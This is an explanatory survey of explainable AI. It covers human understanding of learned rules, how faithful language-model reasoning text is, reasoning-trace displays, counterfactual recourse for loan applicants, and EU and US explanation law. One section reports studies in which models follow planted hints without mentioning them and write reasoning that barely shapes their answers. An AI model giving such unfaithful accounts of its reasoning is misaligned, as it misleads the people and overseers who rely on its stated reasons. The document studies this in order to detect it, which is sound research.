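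The second experiment tested Michie's standard directly. The researchers disguised "grandparent" as a property of invented chemicals, and a learning program found the rules from examples. Of 22 students who saw the same examples, only one found the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before reading the program's rules and 5.24 after. Practice probably explains little of this gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33. All these students had a background in logic, so the experiment does not show that a patient or a caretaker would benefit from rules in this form.

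### When a correct rule makes people worse

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that learned rules can also do harm. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, so players would not recognise it. A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures.

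The rule for winning in two moves uses the idea of a *pair*, two of your own marks in a line whose third place is empty:

> Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.

Your opponent can block only one pair, so you win with the other. The rule for winning in three moves is much harder and takes seven rules to write out in full. You have to make exactly one pair, which your opponent will block, and the position after the block must let you win in two moves by the rule above.

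Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, but only half saw the explanations. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling first scores, 29 in each group. The explanations helped people with wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but made no difference on wins in one move. People who saw the explanations got worse at wins in three moves (p = 0.005), although the rules were correct. Ai and colleagues think these people learned only part of the rule and applied that.

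The trials were meant to test their idea of a *cognitive window*, which they based on research in cognitive science. It consists of two conditions that an explanation has to meet before it can help:

1. The rules must be few and simple enough for people to learn completely. Otherwise the explanation does harm.
2. Applying the rules must take less mental effort than solving the problem without them. Otherwise the explanation brings no benefit.

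The second condition would explain the wins in one move, since a player can see a winning move about as easily as apply a rule for finding one. But counting pairs saves the player from imagining every reply.

For the first condition, the researchers estimate how many possible programs a learner would have to choose between:

> number of possible programs = mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

Here n is the number of rules, m the number of patterns that a rule can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. With four patterns, two concepts and at most two conditions, two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group seldom covered more than two rules, and a small group of students seldom covered more than four. The researchers took two and four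 rules as the limits.

The limits are less certain than the formula suggests, because they come from the same trials that the researchers used to confirm the theory. After a standard correction for testing three kinds of position, the benefit for two-move wins would no longer be statistically significant, but the harm for three-move wins would be. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The trials establish fairly well that a correct explanation can make people play worse, but not exactly how long it has to be to do so.

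A later trial suggests that brevity can matter more than polish. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper with almost the same title as Muggleton's, reports a trial in which 144 people learned to find faults in electrical circuits. Language models' explanations did not help them, although AI judges had rated explanations of this kind above short templates. Brief explanations by experts helped the 56 people who had started well, but the researchers looked at this subgroup only afterwards.

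### When the English does not match the logic

Most readers need rules in ordinary language, but translating them can introduce errors. *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (Zhang, Röder and colleagues, 2025) used a learning program to describe which questions a question-answering system gets right. A simple description in the paper's notation is "∃hasIriAnswer.Place", which means the system can answer questions whose answer is a place. The real descriptions were much longer, and ChatGPT translated them into English.

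The researchers then asked 41 people, recruited among computer scientists, to predict from two of these translations whether the system would answer 20 questions correctly. On 16 of the questions, most participants predicted correctly. Individual accuracy may have differed from 80%, because a narrow majority on a question counts as much as a unanimous one. The survey also included only questions for which the logical description was correct, so it tested whether people understood the descriptions, not whether the descriptions were accurate. On the full data, the two descriptions scored just 0.56 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

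The researchers traced the majority's wrong answers to two kinds of error. One description contained the property "manifestation of", which ChatGPT translated as "something that has a type or form". The data for each question still used the original label, so participants overlooked the property. The other description contained "not an agent", where "agent" is a technical category in the database. ChatGPT explained this as not being a person, and participants applied the everyday meaning. Both translations read well, so participants had no reason to doubt them.

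The words "and" and "or" can also make a rule ambiguous. In "Wait if the lift is busy or the hall is crowded and the parcel is not urgent", "not urgent" could apply only to the crowded hall or to the busy lift as well. If the parcel is urgent, the lift is busy and the hall is empty, the robot should wait under the first reading but go under the second. A designer can catch such errors by asking someone who has seen only the English version to apply it to a few cases, then comparing the answers with those of the original rule. The wording should also keep the labels that readers will see on the screen.

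### Choosing conditions, terms and splits

The number of conditions should depend on whether readers will have the rule in front of them. Lage's participants were about as accurate with ten lines as with two when they could see the lines and take their time. A developer can therefore work with a page of rules, but a caretaker who has to remember them should get two or three short ones, given how much people forgot of even a small tree. People also tend to like short explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants preferred two reasons for a meeting time to three or four, though the study measured their preference rather than how well they could use the reasons.

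A new term is worth defining if it replaces a lot of text or if the reader will use it often. "Held up" might suit a dispatcher who manages the robots all day, but "the lift is busy or the hall is crowded" is better for a visitor, who then doesn't have to look up a definition.

A rule needs to be split when people cannot learn it all at once. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a simple part first and building on it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a sequence of explanations that helped people rediscover an efficient way of sorting. Each part should be true on its own, since some readers will remember only one. For example, "The robot always waits when its battery is low" is true without the other parts. But "The robot waits when the lift is busy" is wrong for urgent parcels, so that exception has to stay in the same sentence.

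## Using a language model to explain itself or another system

ChatGPT's English versions of logical rules read well even when they were wrong. Language models can now write equally fluent explanations of almost any decision, including their own, and readers usually cannot tell how an explanation was produced. Suppose the doctor reads, "The dose is lower because creatinine has risen." A language model could have produced that sentence in three ways.

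### Three origins of the same sentence

The sentence may belong to the model's *reasoning text*, which many models write before they answer and which is also called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, using everything it has written so far, so the sentence about creatinine can affect the dose that follows. But the model still has the patient's record and may get the dose directly from that. Training does little to prevent this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and the right output format without directly considering the content of the reasoning. The text therefore had to help produce correct answers without necessarily being a valid argument for them.

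The model may instead have written the sentence after giving the dose, so the sentence could not have affected the dose. In that case, the model composed a justification from the record, the dose and what it had learned about kidneys, much as it could for a dose that somebody else had chosen. Because the same network produced both the dose and the justification, the justification may draw on some of the same internal states as the dose, but it doesn't have to.

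Finally, the sentence may be a translation of another program's result. That program set creatinine back to 0.9, found that the dose returned to 1,000 mg, and passed this result to the language model to put into words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out that such an explanation depends on two links. The program's result has to represent the dosing model correctly, and the prose has to represent the result correctly. Either link can fail, but an engineer can check each separately.

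Products often combine these forms. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning text. Such a summary can accurately describe the reasoning text even when that text had little influence on the answer.

### How much the reasoning text affects the answer

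In early tests, researchers added a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B" to a question and checked whether the model followed the hint and mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often followed hints without mentioning them. These tests show what a model's written reasoning leaves out, but not whether the steps it includes affect the answer.

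Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step. They stopped a model just before a step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. Then they did the same from just after the step:

> importance of a step = share of reruns that reach the original answer from just after the step − share that reach it from just before

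In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This remark had no effect on how often it reached its answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the rate rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have had little reason to think one remark mattered more than the other.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the share by more than ten percentage points. In the smallest model they tested, answering without its extended reasoning mode, only 1.8% of steps qualified. They then trained other language models to find these steps from the text alone. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55–60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right. Consequential steps may be easier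 to find when the answer is wrong partly because they are often just the steps in which the model states its answer. The method could still help a developer find where a solution went wrong, but someone reading a correct solution could easily mistake a step that had little effect for an important one.

A hint can leave a model's written reasoning with no effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave a model accounts of personal disputes in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. When they added a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with that view 95% of the time, up from 37% without the hint. The share of responses in which at least one reasoning step affected the answer fell from 58% to 15%, so even steps that mentioned the hint mostly had no effect.

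A faithful step can still score zero. If a model always gets a certain sum right, every rerun will include that sum, and the step will score zero even though the answer depends on it. The experiments were mostly on mathematics and used models with at most eight billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Reasoning text is probably most informative on problems near the limit of what the model can do. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that the text tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while responses to easy ones often did not. They cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the steps after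 that point have limited effect. However, a doctor has no way of knowing which patients' cases are near the model's limit.

The evidence on explanations that models write after making a decision is older. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* cites Madsen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models were often inconsistent and unreliable when asked to explain themselves. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how reliable current models are.

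A developer can test a particular explanation more directly by changing the factors that the model's reasoning text presented as decisive and checking whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes this test and says developers could also train models to pass such tests. The same check works for an explanation written afterwards.

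### Text that helps the model and text that helps the reader

Even faithful reasoning text may be hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, investigated whether the text that is best for training a model is also the text that people find clearest. They used questions about events that overlap in time, with the relevant facts supplied, and compared four kinds of text:

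- raw reasoning text from DeepSeek R1
- summaries of that text in under 100 words
- explanations written after the answer
- verifiably correct traces, which a program built by extracting the relevant facts.

GPT-4o-mini, a different model, wrote the summaries and the explanations. One hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, rated five examples each.

| Rating | Raw R1 text | Summaries | Explanations afterwards | Verifiably correct traces |
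|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Found no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People rated the raw text worst on every measure of clarity and found it the most demanding and frustrating. They rated the correct traces clearest, but reported more effort with them (2.86) than with summaries (2.39) or explanations (2.17).

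The researchers also trained four models, with roughly one to eight billion parameters, on each kind of text paired with correct answers. Three of the four became most accurate with the raw R1 text. The correct traces, which people had found clearest, and the deliberately incorrect ones were among the least useful for training. The study does not establish why. One plausible reason is that long, repetitive working gives a model more to learn from but is tedious for a person to read.

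Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text to improve the model and produce explanations for people separately. A developer who instead shortens the reasoning to please readers may make the answers worse. But a separate explanation loses the one advantage of reasoning text, that it could have influenced the answer, so it needs its own test of faithfulness. The ratings cannot replace that test, because "consistent with the given facts" compares the explanation with the question, not with what the model computed. For example, an explanation can fit every fact in a patient's record and still give the wrong reason for the dose.

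### Making reasoning text easier to follow

Another option is to keep the reasoning text and help people find their way through it. Even a small reasoning model may write more than 15,000 tokens on average for a mathematical question. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a second language model divides the text into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and then summarises each phase. The reader sees the phases as blocks or on a timeline and can click through to the original words.

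Eighteen people tried both displays and the plain text. With either display, their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. They also found the task easier with the timeline and less demanding with the blocks. One participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters". The displays also showed that 88% of the steps for one question, which only required subtracting two dates, were verification or refinement.

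But the displays did not help people judge whether an answer was correct. Seventeen of 18 were right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy enough to check without the reasoning, so there was almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that the reasoning text matches what happens inside the model.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model write its reasoning in steps. Each step has a goal, its premises and a partial result, and contains everything needed to check it. A reader can click on a statement to highlight the earlier statements it depends on. The reader can also correct a wrong step, and the model continues from there. On school mathematics problems, the largest model tested was right about 96% of the time with this format and 95%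 with ordinary reasoning text.

Eighty people then checked four solutions each, two of them wrong. Those with the new format rated it as easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43), but their trust was not significantly higher. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, and their corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time, compared with 60%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the correction figures came from only 37 people, but there is no sign that the new format helped people judge or correct solutions. It made answers about three times as long, which may have offset any benefit from its structure.

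Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch when they tested six reasoning formats with 50 people. They inserted a single known error into some of the solutions. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in simple step-by-step text. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct solutions, and participants trusted these formats but were not very willing to check them.

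Palod and colleagues studied how people judge AI answers they cannot check themselves. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. With the answer alone, participants accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. With an added explanation that argued for the answer, they accepted 75% and 58%. With the model's reasoning text, they accepted 76% and 55%.

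The researchers conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. Reasoning text raised the acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones, and people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with it, compared with 53.8% without any explanation. Arguments both for and against the answer led to the same accuracy, but people accepted fewer of the wrong answers, about 47%. With roughly 100 wrong answers per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. For doctors, accepting a wrong dose is usually worse than rejecting a right one, so arguments on both sides look like the better choice to test next.

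### Putting technical charts into prose

Translation starts from more solid evidence, the output of a method that ran on the model being explained. Truss and colleagues tested it with 128 people and seven technical charts, including heat maps and plots of how much each input mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol received a picture of each chart with some background and wrote a short explanation. Every participant saw all the charts both with and without these explanations.

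On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with less experience with such charts gained more. An earlier round with GPT-4o and 63 people produced similar results.

These ratings measure *perceived* understanding and trust. They cannot establish whether participants read the charts correctly, whether the prose was accurate, or whether trust rose only for predictions that warranted it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that sounds logical may create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend testing comprehension and error detection when the stakes are high.

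Some of the prose also included information that wasn't in the charts. The researchers had prompted the model to include accuracy improvements where available, so its text about a heat map of a circuit board ended with the finding that such maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may be a good reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't help anyone read the map. Perceived understanding rose more for this chart than for any other.

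### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

An accurate explanation can mislead people who use it to answer a question it doesn't address. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation listed how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Participants read the list correctly, but several also used it to decide what the applicant should change. One reasoned that because three features had lowered the score, "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a high value can also lower a score. If an applicant's score is low because they have many loans, taking out more is unlikely to help.

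Another explanation was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. All nine participants used the shape or steepness of the curves to judge which feature had mattered most to the current score, although the curves do not show this. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky* because they hide details that people need to know what they can conclude. Participants filled these gaps with their own assumptions and seldom noticed.

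More information did not reliably help. When participants saw all the explanations side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and treat any agreement with the other explanations as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct them, because it never told them why the first explanation could not answer the question. One participant read about the right method for ranking features and still preferred to use the curves.

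The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that responds in four steps:

1. Work out what the person wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using a prepared description of its purpose, how it works and its limits.
3. If it cannot, explain why.
4. Show an explanation that can.

Suppose someone looking at the curves asks which feature mattered most. The chatbot explains that each curve shows how the score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then lists the features' contributions. The language model interprets the question and words the reply, but standard explanation programs calculate the figures.

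In the main test, 316 people saw either the list or the curves. For each explanation, one group had no chatbot, one had a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and one had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without using a chatbot. The correct answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits explained | Limits explained and a better explanation shown |
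|---|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. For the list, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full version. Some of the improvement over the groups without a chatbot may come from spending more time with the explanations, but time cannot account for the gap between the two chatbot versions, which took about equally long. The larger test did not include the plain chatbot from the interviews. People answered the questions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

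Participants understood the explanations much better with the full version, but they did not find them significantly easier to understand. Measuring only perceived ease would have missed the improvement.

### Follow-up questions and unfounded answers

The same experiment provides the best argument for letting people ask questions. About 77.5% of participants' questions to the chatbot went beyond the explanation on their screen. The experiment required at least five questions per applicant, which may have inflated the figure, but designers cannot expect one fixed explanation to cover everything people want to know.

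The danger is that a language model can answer nearly any question fluently, whether or not anyone has computed the answer. Suppose the doctor asks whether the system would still recommend 750 mg if the infection were in the bone, and the dosing model has no input for the site of infection. A general chatbot might reply with a sensible paragraph about bone infections. It could be good medicine, but it would be false as an account of the dosing system. A better reply is:

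> The dosing system does not use the site of the infection, so its recommendation would stay at 750 mg. The system does not assess whether a bone infection needs a different dose. Please check this with the pharmacist.

This reply gives the doctor a reason to look beyond the recommendation, while the fluent paragraph would suggest that the system had already taken the bone into account.

Follow-up questions are worth allowing if the language model handles only the language. It can interpret the question, choose a program to run and put the result into words, with the figures shown beside the prose. If no program can answer the question, the reply should make that clear. This still fails when the model misunderstands the question, as sometimes happened in the planning system that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Restating the question in the reply, as the model interpreted it, gives the user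 a chance to notice the mistake.

Developers can work with less certain explanations than end users can. If a language model guesses that an empty dialysis field caused a strange dose, an engineer can fill in the field, rerun the case and see within minutes whether the guess was right. A doctor at the bedside or a patient usually cannot run that test, so somebody has to check the guess before presenting it to them as a reason.

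## Giving reasons and options to a person affected by a decision

Someone who is refused a loan usually has only a letter to go on, whereas a doctor who doubts a recommended dose can order a test, and an engineer can rerun the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three things the person affected may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what could lead to a different result. One sentence rarely meets all three needs. "You missed a payment in March" helps an applicant understand a refusal, but it helps her contest it only if she did pay in March, and it doesn't tell her how to get the loan.

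### The nearest change that reverses the decision

Suppose the lender calculates

> score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

and approves applicants who score at least 5. The applicant earns €2,500 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the outcome to be different, for example: "If your monthly income had been €3,500, we would have approved the loan." It resembles the contrastive answers that planning systems give, except that the foil is the decision the applicant had hoped for. A program can find such statements by running the model on altered inputs, so the method works for a neural network as well as for this formula, and the lender doesn't have to publish the model. According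 to Wachter and colleagues, the explanation should ideally alter the inputs as little as possible.

Three single changes would be enough here:

| Change | New score | Can she make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from €2,500 to €3,500 | 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 | Perhaps, with a raise or a better job |
| Missed payments fall from 1 to 0 | 5 − 0 + 1 = 6 | Only if the record is wrong |
| Years at address rise from 1 to 3 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 | Yes, by staying for two more years |

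Which of these is the smallest depends on how the lender compares euros with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input usually varies between people:

> distance = sum of (change in each input ÷ typical spread of that input)

The typical spread is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If it is €800 for income, one missed payment and four years at an address, the three changes have distances of 1.25, 1 and 0.5. The nearest change is then to stay at the same address for two more years, which doesn't help someone who needs a car for a job next month. Wachter and colleagues accept that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the closest one. A €500 raise and one more year at the address would also give a score of 5 (6 − 3 + 2), and she may find that easier than any of the changes in the table.

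A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical results. In one test, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. When the measure ignored how much each input typically varies, the search found that one student would have received an average prediction with an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the formula above, the search kept that student's grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

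### Changes that a person can make

The missed payment is the only item that lowered the applicant's score, so an honest explanation of the refusal has to include it. But if she did miss the payment, it is also the only item she cannot change. A list of reasons is therefore a poor guide to her options, although some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed about credit limits used one that way.

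*Recourse* is a set of steps that a person can take to obtain a different decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) was among the first papers to study it formally. It sorts a model's inputs by whether and how people can change them. For example, people cannot lower their age, and they can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Other inputs, such as marital status, can change, but a lender should not advise anyone to change them.

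Their program then searches for the easiest change that a particular person could make. It is designed for models that add up weighted inputs, like the lender's formula, and took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments. It can also give the applicant a list of options. In their invented example, an applicant refused by a lender could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

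The search can also prove that no such change exists, which is useful to know before a lender starts using a model. A pensioner with a fixed income of €1,500, two missed payments and one year at the same address scores 3 − 6 + 1 = −2. Under the lender's formula, the pensioner will pass after seven more years at that address. If the lender counts at most five years, the score can never exceed 2, and the pensioner cannot qualify for a loan. This change to the formula looks minor, and the pensioner's letter would not reveal it. Ustun and colleagues show that even a simple model that anyone can read may leave some people without recourse, and that one unchangeable input can be enough to cause this. They also warn about recourse that is possible only in theory, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

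### When one change causes another

Suppose the applicant reads that she needs €3,500 a month, finds a job in another city that pays exactly that, and moves. Her years at her address drop to zero, and her new score is 7 − 3 + 0 = 4. The lender refuses her again, even though she did what the explanation suggested. The statement about her income was true, but it assumed that everything else would stay the same.

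Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) prove in *Algorithmic Recourse* that, in general, advice based on counterfactuals is guaranteed to work only if the things a person changes do not affect any of the model's other inputs. In one of their examples, a team wants a higher yield from a rice paddy and can choose its altitude. The model may predict a better harvest at a higher altitude if all else is equal, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so moving the paddy may not help.

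Side effects can also make a goal easier to reach. In a loan example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank adds a person's annual salary to five times their savings and requires a total of $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual, which assumes that savings stay the same, would ask for a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to their savings, so a salary of $85,000 is enough (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The ordinary counterfactual therefore asks for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary. To avoid this, Karimi and colleagues include the effects of each action on the other inputs when they search for the least demanding set of actions that reverses the decision.

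Finding recourse, meaning actions that would reverse a decision, requires a model of what causes what, which lenders seldom have. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that finds recourse with high probability using only information about which inputs affect which others, not by how much.

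In simple cases, the lender could let applicants supply the missing knowledge. The applicant knows that the new job means moving. If the lender's website let her enter a salary of €3,500 and a new address together, she would see the score of 4 before she signed anything. She would also see that she could pass after a year in the new city, or at once with a salary of €4,000.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. They also intended counterfactuals to help people check for mistakes in the data. If the missed payment is a clerical error, correcting it changes only that database entry, not her income or address, so her score becomes 6, as the counterfactual predicts. A plain counterfactual is therefore reliable for contesting a wrong record, but advice about changing one's life has to account for side effects.

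### Advice that expires

Recourse also depends on the lender keeping the same model. Ustun and colleagues define it for a fixed model, and Wachter and colleagues say only that a person may "possibly" receive a better decision. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to €3,500 after four months without moving, but the lender has meanwhile increased the pass mark to 6. Her score of 5 is then too low for her to get the loan.

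Researchers call recourse that survives such changes *robust*, a subject of *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). A lender can make recourse more robust by adding a safety margin. If the letter had asked for €4,000, she would have passed even with the higher mark. But every applicant would then have to aim for more than the current formula requires, and some would give up. The lender can instead promise to honour the stated conditions for a fixed time, which moves the risk from the applicant to the lender, who controls the model. Emphasising changes that make someone better able to repay also makes sense, because a new formula will almost certainly still count income but might well drop years at the address.

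A letter that covers all three needs could read:

> We have refused your application because your score was 3 and we require 5. A computer program calculated the score from your monthly income (€2,500), your missed payments (one) and your time at your current address (one year). The missed payment lowered your score by 3 points. If you did not miss this payment, please send us proof. Without the missed payment, your score would be 6 and we would approve the loan. If the record is correct, you would pass with an income of €3,500 at your current address. We will honour this condition for six months. You would also pass after two more years at the same address with the same income and no new missed payments, but our rules may have changed by then. If you plan to move, please ask us for a new calculation first. You can ask Ms Berger to review this decision.

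### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that it does contain such a right.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Viennese court that heard her case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

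An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the woman affected by the decision should receive the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held instead that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

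The suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left it to the national court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. "With €3,500 a month, we would have approved the loan" does not reveal that the lender also counted years at the address, so a single counterfactual may not be enough. The letter above avoids this problem by listing every input. Printing the lender's formula as well would do no harm, because it is short and the Court objected to complex formulas.

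The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Viennese court confirms that the real assessment of CK differed from the result she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Austria's general rule against access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR.

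This right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies cannot easily avoid it by buying scores from someone else, because the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it (Arthur Cox, 2025). But a lender whose staff actually assess each case themselves may fall outside the rule.

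### Whether the EU has postponed Article 86

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. Article 86, which Górski (2026) quotes in full in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, such as a lender, not on its developer.

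In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Strictly speaking, the EU did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 113, which applies the Act from that date with a list of exceptions. One exception moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but none mentions Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

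But the right may be of little use for now. Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender can therefore argue that no credit system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant can reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that legislators would have named Article 86 if they had meant to delay it.

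The lender has a better argument under Article 111, by which the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company that keeps its old model could therefore remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027.

The date may not matter much for consumer loans. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does. The directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Job applicants have no such directive, so the uncertainty about Article 86 affects them more.

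### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a much older duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* with the specific, principal reasons. For the applicant in the example, the notice would give the missed payment as a reason. This would help her understand the refusal and spot an error, but the notice would not have to include €3,500 or any other way to get the loan. Ustun and colleagues propose that these notices also list changes that would be enough to get the credit approved.

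Lenders must still send applicants adverse-action notices, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has withdrawn its guidance on how this duty applies to AI. The Bureau had issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on credit decisions that use complex algorithms. According to *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a summary by the consultancy FedFin, lenders had to send these notices even if another company had supplied the model. A later circular covered the proper use of the Bureau's sample forms.

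The Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and announced that it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn when the law firm updated it on 2 April 2026. Since the guidance was never binding, its withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties to applicants, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using it in court. But the Bureau is now less likely to act against a lender that sends vague reasons.

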